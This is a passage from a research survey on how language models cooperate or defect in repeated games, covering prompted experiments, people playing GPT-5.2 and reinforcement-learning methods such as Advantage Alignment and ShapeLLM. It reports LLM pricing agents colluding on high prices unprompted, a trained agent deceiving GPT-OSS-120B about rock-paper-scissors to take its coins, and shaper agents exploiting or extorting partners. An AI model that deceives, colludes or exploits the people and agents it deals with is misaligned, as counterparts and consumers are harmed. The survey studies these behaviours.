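| 0.7 | 0.43 | 1.86 | 86% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.77 | 77% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.84 | 84% | 70% |

The models' cooperation shows no trend as the probability of another round changes, and Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the effect of repetition is insensitive to that probability. They cite a study by Pal and colleagues that found the same.

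But the same models cooperated only about 10 percent of the time in a single round, and most of that came from GPT-4o. Adding a 70 percent chance of another round, together with the record of past moves, raised cooperation by roughly 76 percentage points. So these models respond very strongly to whether another round is possible, but hardly at all to how likely it is once the chance is high enough. An agent that checked whether δ exceeded the risk threshold would produce the same pattern, and so would one that cooperates whenever a prompt mentions repetition. Telling the two apart would require testing a δ between zero and 0.67, which this experiment did not do.

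The effect was considerably weaker in another version, where the models met a random partner every round and could see that partner's recent moves. Average payoffs imply cooperation rates of 54, 41 and 32 percent at continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Cooperation fell as another round became more likely, the opposite of what theory predicts, and Tewolde and colleagues offer no explanation. When the models could also see the histories of their partner's earlier partners, the rates were 47, 36 and 41 percent. Q-learners also cooperated much less once they changed partners, though they could not see a new partner's record.

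Competition between models instead increased cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switch to whichever model earns more. With a fixed partner and an 80% chance of another round (δ = 0.8), the average payoff rose from 1.77 to 1.98, close to the payoff from full cooperation. Models that defected against reciprocators earned less and lost users.

### Gossip and a stated discount factor

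In the donation game, one player can give up 1 point so that another gains 5. Zhu and colleagues put nine copies of a model in a group and paired them at random, never matching the same two again, so a recipient could not return a donation directly. After each donation or refusal, the recipient sent a public message about the donor, and future partners could use those messages to decide whom to help. The prompt described an endless game and gave a discount factor, although play stopped after 36 rounds.

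Cooperation can be an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least the cost divided by the benefit, which is 0.2 here. The table shows how often each model donated.

| Model | Type | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 | Reasoning | 52% | 65% | 73% |
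| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models cooperated on average 14, 70 and 85 percent of the time at discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, compared with 50, 63 and 87 percent for the chat models. The two groups differ mainly at 0.1, where refusing to donate earns more than donating. In DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's written reasons, the point saved by refusing outweighed the discounted value of a good reputation at 0.1, but not at 0.5 or 0.99.

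The prompt may have made this easier. By default, Zhu and colleagues included some equilibrium theory in it, and DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's explanations of its moves refer to that theory at all three discount factors. Removing the theory at 0.99 hardly affected the DeepSeek reasoner or o4-mini, but Kimi K2 fell from 73 to 46 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 60 to 91 percent. The published comparison covers only 0.99. It is unknown whether the reasoning models would still refuse to donate without the theory at 0.1, where it should matter most.

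Zhu and colleagues also tested the effect of what players are told about the game's length, using a version in which both players could donate at once, which makes each round a prisoner's dilemma. They told some groups that the game would last ten rounds and others that it was endless with a discount factor of 0.99, but both games lasted ten rounds. With gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner cooperated 1 percent of the time when told the game would last ten rounds and 100 percent when told it was endless. The rate went from 5 to 95 percent for o4-mini, but only from 84 to 95 percent for GPT-4o mini.

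Without gossip, a donor's behavior could not affect how later partners treated it, and all four reasoning models refused to cooperate every time, even with a long stated horizon (a discount factor of 0.99). Their cooperation depended on later partners being able to respond to what they did, as the theory requires.

### Dal Bó's experiment with models

Zheng, Zhou and Wang kept much of the wording Dal Bó had used with people, including the die roll and the exchange rate of points into dollars. They told each model that it was a UCLA undergraduate. The payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10 came from one of Dal Bó's two payoff tables. In half the sessions, the game ended at random, and in the other half, the models knew it would last one, two or four rounds. Four copies of each of six models played in pairs in each session.

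| Treatment | People | All models | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.7 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | 9.2% | 33.3% | 100% | 62.5% | 31.2% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0% |
| δ = 0.5 | 27.4% | 38.4% | 100% | 65.2% | 48.4% | 22.7% | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| δ = 0.75 | 37.6% | 37.8% | 98.7% | 65.9% | 36.6% | 13.5% | 4.3% | 0.8% |
| One round | 10.3% | 16.1% | 37.5% | 25.0% | 21.9% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
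| Two rounds | 10.1% | 21.4% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Four rounds | 21.4% | 24.0% | 30.5% | 40.6% | 46.9% | 21.1% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

The pooled figures for models resemble those for people in some conditions. At δ = 0.75, people and models cooperated at almost the same rate, and both cooperated about 15 points less when they knew the game would last four rounds. Zheng, Zhou and Wang conclude that models, like people, cooperate more when future interaction is possible.

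The results for individual models do not support that conclusion well. The two Claude models account for the whole difference in cooperation between the random ending and the four-round game. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated less under the random ending, and the other two models hardly cooperated. The Claude models also cooperated far more in the treatment with δ = 0 than in the one-round game, although both have one round and the same payoffs. Across all six models, describing a single round as a game with a random ending raised cooperation from 16 to 33 percent. Raising δ from 0 to 0.75 then added less than 5 percentage points, compared with 28 for people.

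Zheng, Zhou and Wang acknowledge that models may be reacting to language about the future. The Claude results seem to fit that explanation better than a response to incentives. But the samples are small, with only 32 choices per model in a one-round treatment (four copies playing four matches in each of two sessions).

The near-total defection of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 at δ = 0.75 is harder to interpret. Cooperation is an equilibrium at that horizon, and the basin size is 0.31, so a player should cooperate with a partner who is at least 31 percent likely to reciprocate. But Claude 3.5 cooperated in almost every round even though its partners often defected, so it can't have been punishing them much. Defecting against such a partner earns more at any horizon. Defecting on Claude 3.5 therefore didn't lower the two reasoning models' payoffs, though they may still have failed to account for the value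 of cooperation.

### Newer models and models that reason

In early tests, models did not respond to how likely another round was. In 2023, Kasberger and colleagues had two copies of GPT-3.5 play each other, and both cooperated at high rates whatever the continuation probability or the reward. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), by Elif Akata and colleagues, tested GPT-4 in a series of repeated games. GPT-4 was unforgiving after a single defection, and Anwar and Georgalos note that it too did not respond to the continuation probability. Neither did GPT-4o mini in the two experiments above that included it.

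Tewolde and colleagues found that more recent models mostly defect in a single round and cooperate when the prompt describes repetition. Age can't fully explain which models respond to the prospect of future rounds, because Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model and its cooperation fell from 63 to 47 percent when the chance of the game ending rose from 10 to 25 percent. The developer matters too, as *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences in cooperation between providers as well as between generations of models.

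Another possible explanation is that some models reason before each move. This fits the donation game results well, since the models that held back from cooperating at a discount factor of 0.1 were mostly reasoning models. But Gemini 3 Flash earned about the same in repeated games with reasoning on or off, and it still defected in single-round games without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that non-reasoning models pick up some of this behavior from training on text generated by reasoning models. If so, the distinction between chat and reasoning models may matter less for newer models than it did in the donation game.

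The newest models in these experiments, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, came out in 2025. Behavior changed so much between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 that neither is a reliable guide to how the models of late 2026 behave.

### Recognizing the game

A model may have read hundreds of accounts of the prisoner's dilemma, most of which explain that defection is rational in a single round and that cooperation can be rational if the game continues. It could apply that lesson without working out the best move itself. Experimenters often try to prevent this by hiding the name of the game, but models can still recognize it from the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues reproduce a response from Gemini 3 Flash, which saw only the labels A0 and A1 and a list of payoffs. It immediately identified the game as a classic prisoner's dilemma, then correctly derived the best move.

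Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory can't explain their results because, with random endings and unfamiliar opponents, there is no known winning strategy to copy. They coded a sample of nearly 3,200 of the models' written reasons and found frequent references to the time horizon and the opponent's likely strategy. This shows that the models used the information in the prompt, but they could still have been applying a remembered rule such as "defect if the game will probably end soon". That rule would also produce Gemini's collapse in cooperation at a 75 percent chance of ending.

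Varying the payoffs would be a better test than varying the name. Models could play the two games that Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo gave to people at δ = 0.75, which differ only in the loss l. A model following a remembered rule about long games should cooperate equally in both, but one that accounts for the risk of being the only cooperator should cooperate much less when l is 8 than when it is 1, as people did. None of the four experiments above varied the loss in this way.

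### Permanent beginners

People respond weakly to the continuation probability in their first repeated game and strongly after a dozen or more. A prompted model may play every game as if it were its first. Zheng, Zhou and Wang told their models that they would see the record of the current match only, and Tewolde and colleagues cleared the history of play between tournaments. Neither design let models learn that partners in long games tend to reciprocate.

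One of the null results is less surprising given how human beginners behave. In pooled estimates for people, first-round cooperation in the first supergame rises by only about 3 points as δ goes from 0.7 to 0.9. Tewolde and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size, because their averages have standard errors of 1 to 4 points. Their results therefore don't show that the models were less sensitive to δ than human beginners.

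Inexperience explains much less about the other results. Cooperation rose from 0 to 80 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and from 2 to 77 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash without any practice supergames, while human beginners change far less over a similar range. GPT-4o mini's cooperation stayed steady, whereas even human beginners cooperate somewhat less at low continuation probabilities. An experimenter could test the role of experience directly by putting a record of ten or twenty completed supergames in the prompt and then varying δ.

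### How prompts and memory change the results

The prompts in these experiments differ in more than the horizon. Some ask the model to maximize points, while others give it a character. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the moves were labeled blue and yellow, and the prompt described the model as a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies. That instruction is reasonable for simulating people, but a model following it is not supposed to do the calculation that the thresholds describe.

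*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) gave models cooperative or selfish personalities and several ways of exchanging messages. Repetition did not consistently raise cooperation. However, the comparison used decisions from the final round, when the shadow of the future is shortest, so it provides little evidence about how repetition affects earlier rounds.

The amount of history in the prompt can have a large effect even when the stated chance of another round stays the same. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) had copies of each model play together for 200 rounds, told them there was a 99 percent chance of another round, and showed them either the last two rounds or the last forty. It compared seven small open-weight models at three stages of training: trained only to predict text, then trained on examples of good answers, then trained further on preferences or rewards.

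Showing models the past forty rounds instead of the past two lowered cooperation, averaged over six games, by about 1 percentage point in the original models, 8 points after training on examples and 11 points after the final training stage. None of this training was about the games. Liu and colleagues call the decline with longer histories a "memory curse". A likely reason for it is that a longer record includes older defections, which give a model more reasons to retaliate, but the models were tested in self-play, so other explanations are possible.

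One of the six games was a three-player donation game in which each player could give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other two. With forty visible rounds, the final versions of the models cooperated only 9 to 12 percent of the time, even though the prompt implied 99 more rounds on average. In the least favorable version of the game, g is 10, so grim trigger could easily have sustained cooperation. A long stated horizon therefore does not guarantee cooperation in small models. The original models cooperated about 54 percent of the time at every payoff setting. They were not necessarily more inclined to cooperate, since choosing almost at random between two labels would give a similar figure.

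Liu and colleagues also gave different models identical records of past play and changed only the instructions. The models' choices depended on whether the instructions said that the round was the last or that more might follow, so at least some small models use that information.

Some models cooperate regardless of history. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout cooperated in essentially 100 percent of rounds when they answered without reasoning, whether they could see 80 past rounds or none. With no visible history, their cooperation can't depend on reciprocity, so a forecast based on δ would not apply to it. Small differences in the length of a short history also mattered little for larger models. In the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues, cooperation at δ = 0.8 was 85, 77 and 85 percent with two, three and four visible rounds.

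Before relying on such a result, researchers should vary the wording and the memory as well as the horizon, and repeat each condition. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) provides a workable design. It runs a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 30 times per condition on four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, against both fixed strategies and copies of the same model. It also corrects for the number of comparisons, because any of dozens of small prompt changes could appear to have an effect by chance.

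### Pricing agents with a prompt

Sellers can use language models to set prices, and a firm's instructions then set the horizon. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer placed GPT-4 agents in a simulated market like the one Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learners. Each agent saw past prices and profits and wrote notes to itself for later rounds. No one told the agents to collude, yet they soon charged more than the competitive price.

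The wording of the prompt also affected how high prices were. Two versions of the prompt told the agent to maximize its user's long-run profit. Prices were higher when the prompt added that the agent should not undermine profitability than when it added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. The stated horizon can't explain the difference, since it was the same in both. A firm could therefore raise prices by choosing an innocent-looking phrase, without changing any term in the threshold formulas.

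A language-model agent is easier to test for punishment than a Q-learner in one respect, because its weights stay fixed during play. A researcher can force a deviation by adding a price cut to the market history, then see what price the agent sets next. The researcher can then give the agent the same history with a sentence saying that the market closes after the next round. If the agent still sets a high price, the prospect of later rounds is probably not the reason.

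### People playing GPT-5.2

When one player is a person, that person's beliefs matter as much as the model's horizon. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play seven supergames each at δ = 0.8, with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0. One group played GPT-5.2 without communication, a second could chat with it before the first round of each supergame, and a third could chat with it before every round. A fourth group chatted with another person before every round.

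| Partner | Chat | Participants' cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | About 77% |

The 49 percent is close to the forecast of about one half for two people playing this game. But GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten supergames and rarely defected first, so most of the defection came from the participants. Its play is best described as tit-for-tat, against which steady cooperation earns an average of 150 points over a supergame of expected length and constant defection earns 105. Participants who always defected gave up nearly a third of their potential earnings, presumably because they did not know how the model would play.

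A single conversation removed much of that doubt and raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, with the payoffs and δ unchanged. Free-form messages had a similar effect in groups of people. Chatting again before later rounds added almost nothing. Anwar and Georgalos suggest this was because GPT-5.2 was so predictable that there was little left to discuss.

Cooperation with GPT-5.2 was about 8 points higher than with another person when both could chat throughout. The difference is borderline statistically significant and can't be distinguished from zero in the last three supergames. Several earlier experiments found that people cooperate less when they know they face a machine, as participants did against the learner trained on imitated people. The results may be compatible, because this reluctance is clearest in one-shot games without communication. Anwar and Georgalos had no group in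 which two people played without chat, so they can't tell whether people would cooperate less with GPT-5.2 than with each other when chat is unavailable.

People also seemed to use different strategies against GPT-5.2 than against each other. With chat before every round, an estimated 40 percent played tit-for-tat against another person, but none did against GPT-5.2. An estimated 40 percent cooperated unconditionally with GPT-5.2. These shares are uncertain because so few partners defected. Participants nearly always kept promises to cooperate, but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. GPT-5.2 punished for longer than people did, so a person who defects on it once, perhaps after guessing that the supergame is about to end, may lose more than they would against another person.

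## Training language models on repeated games

Prompted language models often cooperate when their instructions mention later rounds. That cooperation usually disappears when the models are trained with reinforcement learning to earn more points in the game, even at discount factors well above both thresholds. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to play the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, and all of them learned to defect. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, got the same result with pairs of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google.

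| | Piche and colleagues | Garcia Segura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 1, 0 |
| Rounds per game | 10 | 20 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.9 | 1 |
| Weight of all later rounds at the first move | 5.5 | 19 |
| Weight needed to meet the risk threshold (g + l) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Points per round after training | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Later rounds carry several times the weight that the risk threshold requires, yet both pairs earn exactly the payoff for mutual defection. The survey's equation predicts that people playing the first game with a continuation probability of 0.9 would cooperate 76 percent of the time in the opening round by the fifteenth supergame.

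The fixed number of rounds doesn't seem to explain the failure to cooperate. Backward induction rules out cooperation when players know which round is last, but Piche and colleagues found no difference between games of fixed and random length. Garcia Segura and colleagues showed their ordinary learners only the previous round, so those learners couldn't tell when the game was about to end.

### Why defection pays from the first update

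Both experiments used policy-gradient methods. Piche and colleagues call theirs multi-agent GRPO, after group relative policy optimization, a common method for training language models to reason. It runs a group of games from the same random seed. The score for a move in round t is the agent's own discounted reward from round t onward, minus the average of the same sum in the other games of the group. Because the score includes rewards from later rounds, the collapse can't be explained by training that ignored a move's later effects.

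The score doesn't account for the partner's learning. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard term "naive learner" for an agent that treats its partner's policy as fixed when it computes its own update. Two naive learners reach mutual defection as follows.

1. At the start of training, the partner's next move hardly depends on what the learner just did.
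2. Defection therefore has no later cost. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it earns 1 point more than cooperation in every round, whatever the partner does, and no discount factor changes that.
3. Both learners make the same calculation and defect more often. The best reply to a partner that mostly defects is also to defect.
4. Punishing a defection could teach the partner to cooperate, but that benefit would arrive through the partner's later updates. The learner's score doesn't include them, so training gives it no reason to start punishing.

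Garcia Segura and colleagues measured the first step directly by recording how often untrained Gemma cooperated after each outcome, using different pairs of letters as names for the two moves. The table covers rounds after the model cooperated.

| Letters for cooperate and defect | Cooperation after partner cooperated | Cooperation after partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| H, K | 89% | 89% |
| N, Y | 38% | 87% |
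| I, X | 21% | 75% |

With the first pair of letters, the model ignored the partner's move. With the other two pairs, it was much more likely to cooperate after the partner had exploited it, which rewards the partner for defecting.

This is a problem of beliefs like the one that basin size measures, with the starting share of conditional cooperators as the belief. In an endless game with γ = 0.9 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the basin size is 0.06, which makes cooperation look almost certain. But that figure assumes that all other partners always defect, whereas many untrained models cooperate unconditionally. Suppose a share p of partners play grim trigger and the rest always cooperate. Cooperating then earns 1/(1 − γ) on the normalized scale, and always defecting earns 1 + g against grim trigger and (1 + g)/(1 − γ) against the others. Cooperating is better only if

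p × γ ≥ g/(1 + g).

The right-hand side is the equilibrium threshold, which is 0.5 in this game, so p must be at least 0.56. Unconditional cooperators weaken a learner's incentive to cooperate more than constant defectors do, because a conditional cooperator loses l only once against a defector but gives up g in every round that it doesn't exploit an unconditional cooperator.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) models gradient learners mathematically and reaches nearly the same condition. In its game, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. A partner's reciprocity, r, is its probability of cooperating after cooperation minus its probability of cooperating after defection. A learner gives up c with one more cooperative move and gets back b × r, so it gains from cooperating more only if r is above c/b, which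 is also the equilibrium threshold in this game. The model uses long-run average payoffs, so its learners are as patient as possible. With a discount factor γ, the condition becomes r × γ > c/b because the partner's response comes a round later. A longer horizon therefore only multiplies the partner's existing reciprocity, and patience doesn't help if r is zero.

### Learning that anticipates learning

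If the trouble is that each learner ignores the other's learning, a natural remedy is to include it. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, was the first method to do this. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ the first agent's expected return. A naive learner improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂) with θ₂ held constant. A LOLA agent instead improves

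V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the update it expects its partner to make next. That update depends on θ₁. If the first agent answers cooperation with cooperation, the partner's update moves toward cooperation, and the first agent now gets credit for that. Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Researchers call this family of methods opponent shaping. LOLA needs to know how the partner learns, and the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2022 successor, M-FOS, that does not use an explicit model of the partner. M-FOS treats the partner's entire learning process as one long game and maximizes reward over many of the partner's updates.

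Advantage Alignment, by Juan Agustin Duque and colleagues, is cheap enough for language models. It assumes that the partner favors moves from which it expects to earn more, so a learner can influence the partner by changing what those moves earn. In practice this means adding one term to the ordinary score:

score in round t = A(t) + βγ × B(t) × [γA(t−1) + γ²A(t−2) + …]

A(t) is the learner's advantage, meaning how much better the learner did from round t onward than in the comparison games. B(t) is the partner's advantage in the same round, and β sets the strength of the term. The sum in brackets is large and positive if the learner has recently done well.

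Suppose that β is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and a cooperative move has an advantage of −0.2 for the learner and +1 for its partner. If the learner's advantage was +1 in the previous round and zero in earlier ones, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.405. Adding this to the learner's −0.2 gives about +0.2, so training reinforces cooperation. If the previous advantage was −1, the total is about −0.6 and training discourages cooperation. The term encourages reciprocity because it rewards the learner for helping its partner after good rounds and withholding help after bad ones.

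The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count in both advantages, as in ordinary training. It also sets how much earlier rounds count when the learner decides whether to help. With γ = 0.9, the result from five rounds ago has 66 percent of the weight of the last round's result, and with γ = 0.5 it has 6 percent. If γ is 0, the extra term vanishes and the learner maximizes only single-round rewards.

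Unlike the thresholds, this score depends on the scale of the payoffs. Doubling every payoff doubles A(t) and quadruples the extra term, because the term multiplies two advantages. Piche and colleagues therefore divided rewards by a constant, 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 100 in their other games. They also found that when β was too high, agents learned to make their own advantages negative, which raised the product without improving play.

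### Three games with and without the extra term

Piche and colleagues trained models on three games of ten rounds each. They presented the prisoner's dilemma without its name and called the moves A and B. In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. If their requests add up to more than is available, each player gets a share in proportion to their request. Both do best over time if each item goes to the player who values it more. In Trust-and-Split, the players divide only coins, and each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other, so they must exchange messages to learn who should get the coins. The discount factor was 0.9 in the first two games and 0.96 in Trust-and-Split.

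Under multi-agent GRPO, every model became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models' payoffs started above the mutual-defection level and gradually fell to it. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to ask for the maximum amount of every item, even those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly but still asked for all the coins.

With Advantage Alignment, Qwen2.5-7B learned to cooperate with itself in the prisoner's dilemma, earning 2.96 points a round out of 3 in the runs that tested each component. Against an agent that always defected, it lost only the first round. When Piche and colleagues set β to 0 and changed nothing else, it earned 1.0 points a round.

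Trust-and-Split shows why reciprocity is a better goal than generosity. A third kind of agent, trained with GRPO on the sum of both players' rewards, cooperated almost perfectly when playing copies of itself, where the maximum average is 50 points a round.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, own reward | Same | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| GRPO, summed rewards | Same | 49.9 | 49.9 |
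| Advantage Alignment | Same | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| GRPO, summed rewards | GRPO, own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | GRPO, own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | GRPO, summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The agents trained on summed rewards lost badly to greedy ones, while those trained with Advantage Alignment lost little to them and took somewhat more than their share from the unconditionally generous agents. In Split No-Comm, the Advantage Alignment agents earned 110 points a round with each other, about 86 percent of the maximum, compared with 82.5 for pairs of defectors.

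Some runs failed, which the averages don't show. Out of eight runs for each game, one run of the prisoner's dilemma was unstable, and two runs of each other game ended in greedy play. In the failed runs, the model gradually stopped following the required output format, so the training software may be as much the cause as the game.

Piche and colleagues then froze a trained agent and trained a new one against it with ordinary GRPO. This amounts to the retraining test for whether learned cooperation is a best reply, and the new agent learned to cooperate. The result is the best evidence for the explanation above, because the same kind of training destroys cooperation in self-play but produces it when the partner already reciprocates. When the frozen partner was instead GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI run with little reasoning, the new agent learned to cheat in Trust-and-Split. For example,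 it claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS accepted the claim and gave up its coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano ended the same way.

### Shaping a partner in order to exploit it

Anticipating a partner's learning does not necessarily lead to cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues built a method called ShapeLLM, which trains one agent (the shaper) over a longer horizon than its partner. The two play five 20-round games in a row. The partner, a naive learner, updates its weights after every game. The shaper updates only after all five, to maximize its total over the whole series. Its prompt includes a running count of how often each outcome has occurred. The shaper never sees the partner's weights, but it can see how the partner's behavior changes.

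| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper ended up defecting in almost every round while its partner cooperated. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing. This outcome isn't an equilibrium, because the partner could have raised its payoff from 0.10 to about 1 by defecting. Further training with enough exploration might therefore end it.

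The shaper also exploited its partner in chicken, where each player wants the other to swerve, and in matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In the stag hunt, both players earn the most by hunting stag together, but hunting hare is safer. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, but when the pair included a shaper, both players learned to hunt stag.

To get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues had to change the shaper's rewards. They raised its payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the partner's payoffs unchanged. The partner still had the usual incentive to defect, but it learned to cooperate. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' points did not work. This gave the shaper an incentive to cooperate unconditionally, and the partner's best reply was to defect, much as greedy agents exploited those trained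 on summed rewards in Trust-and-Split.

Extra information alone doesn't explain the shaper's success. A naive learner given outcome counts for the current game still ended in mutual defection. But the shaper's learning rate in the prisoner's dilemma was also a tenth of its partner's, and no control isolated the effect of that difference. Slow learning could matter by itself, because it gives a faster partner a nearly fixed strategy to adapt to.

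### Which partners an agent trains with

Wolfe and Plotkin found that differences in learning speed can lead learners to cooperate without any shaping. They simulated 2,500 gradient learners that all played one another, with b = 1 and c = 0.5. When every learner had the same learning rate, the population ended up always defecting. When rates varied from 0.01 to 0.39 with the same average, it settled on a version of tit-for-tat that always reciprocates cooperation and forgives about half of defections.

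In both populations, learners first stopped forgiving defections. Whether they went on to cooperate depended on how much reciprocity was left. In the population with varied learning rates, the slow learners had changed less and still reciprocated, so the fast learners got higher payoffs by cooperating with them. Cooperation still developed if every learner was switched to the same low rate after that point, but switching a uniform population to varied rates then didn't restore it. By Wolfe and Plotkin's condition, if tit-for-tat players make up more than a third of a population and the rest always defect, every learner moves toward reciprocity, at least while forgiveness stays near zero.

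This result comes from simulated strategies with exact gradients, and it depends on having a population. Adding random noise to the updates also produced cooperation in large groups, but an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended up defecting, and most experiments with language models train pairs.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) changed the partner pool more directly in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained small sequence models, which read the full record of a game but are not language models, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The agents played another learner in half of their games and a fixed strategy, with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each outcome, in the other half. They learned to cooperate with each other under two different training algorithms. They ended in mutual defection without the random strategies,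 or if they were told at the start which strategy or kind of partner they faced.

The random strategies don't reciprocate on average, so they can't have made cooperation pay by themselves. Weis and colleagues trace the effect to a chain of three steps, and tested each one separately:

1. An agent trained only on random strategies learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it.
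2. A new agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. It rewarded the first agent's cooperation just enough to keep it coming, and took the larger share of the points.
3. Two such extorting agents, trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation until both cooperated.

An agent that already knows who its partner is doesn't need to learn the first step, which would explain why identifying the partner prevented cooperation. Variety among partners isn't enough on its own. Piche and colleagues drew half of their agents' opponents from earlier versions of the same agent, and without the Advantage Alignment term every run still ended in greedy play. Earlier versions of a naive learner probably differ more in how often they cooperate than in whether they reciprocate.

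### Other games, horizons and partners

The strongest evidence that trained strategies carry over comes from tests with new partners. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost little to constant defectors, unconditional cooperators or new learners. The ShapeLLM method also worked against partners that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 percent of the time, but Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a separate shaper for each, so the result doesn't show that a single trained agent can handle all three.

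In the one test of new horizons, shapers trained on 20-round games did just as well in games of 50 and 100 rounds, earning 3.97 points to their partners' 0.09. The partners saw only the previous round and could not tell that the game was longer, so the test is weak evidence about whether agents adjust to a new horizon.

Piche and colleagues trained separate agents for each game and did not report testing any agent on a game it had not been trained on. Their method did not transfer to another model without adjustment. When they trained Olmo 3 7B on Trust-and-Split with the settings they used for Qwen, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model produced malformed text.

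Two methods from 2026 aim for broader transfer. Lee and colleagues trained a small network to produce an agent's learning rule, using only the agent's own experience and payoffs. They then applied the rule learned on the prisoner's dilemma to chicken and the stag hunt without retraining it. The rule transfers between games, but an agent still has to learn each new game from scratch.

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added a low-compute approximation of LOLA to the training of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B. The models improved on a set of unfamiliar strategic games. But one training game was purely cooperative and the other purely competitive, so neither posed the conflict of a social dilemma. The method's credit assignment is also unusual in that the only reward comes at the end of a conversation, and each earlier reply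 gets a fixed fraction of the credit given to the same player's next reply. Opening moves therefore get the least credit, even though in a repeated dilemma they have the most rounds still to come after them.

General training can also change how models play repeated games. In the three-stage comparison by Liu and colleagues, cooperation fell more steeply in post-trained models than in the original ones as cooperating required a larger sacrifice. The difference between the two post-trained stages also changed between single decisions and repeated play, so a one-round test is a poor guide to how a model will behave in a long game.

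### The untested discount factor

None of these language-model experiments reported the effect of varying the discount factor alone. Garcia Segura and colleagues kept it at 1. Piche and colleagues tried 0.9 and 0.96 while also tuning β, but did not publish a comparison of the two. Both values are far above the thresholds for their prisoner's dilemma, so even a published comparison would not have tested the theory's main prediction. They also found that fixed and random game lengths gave the same results, but that comparison tested the effect of how a game ends rather than the weight placed on future rewards.

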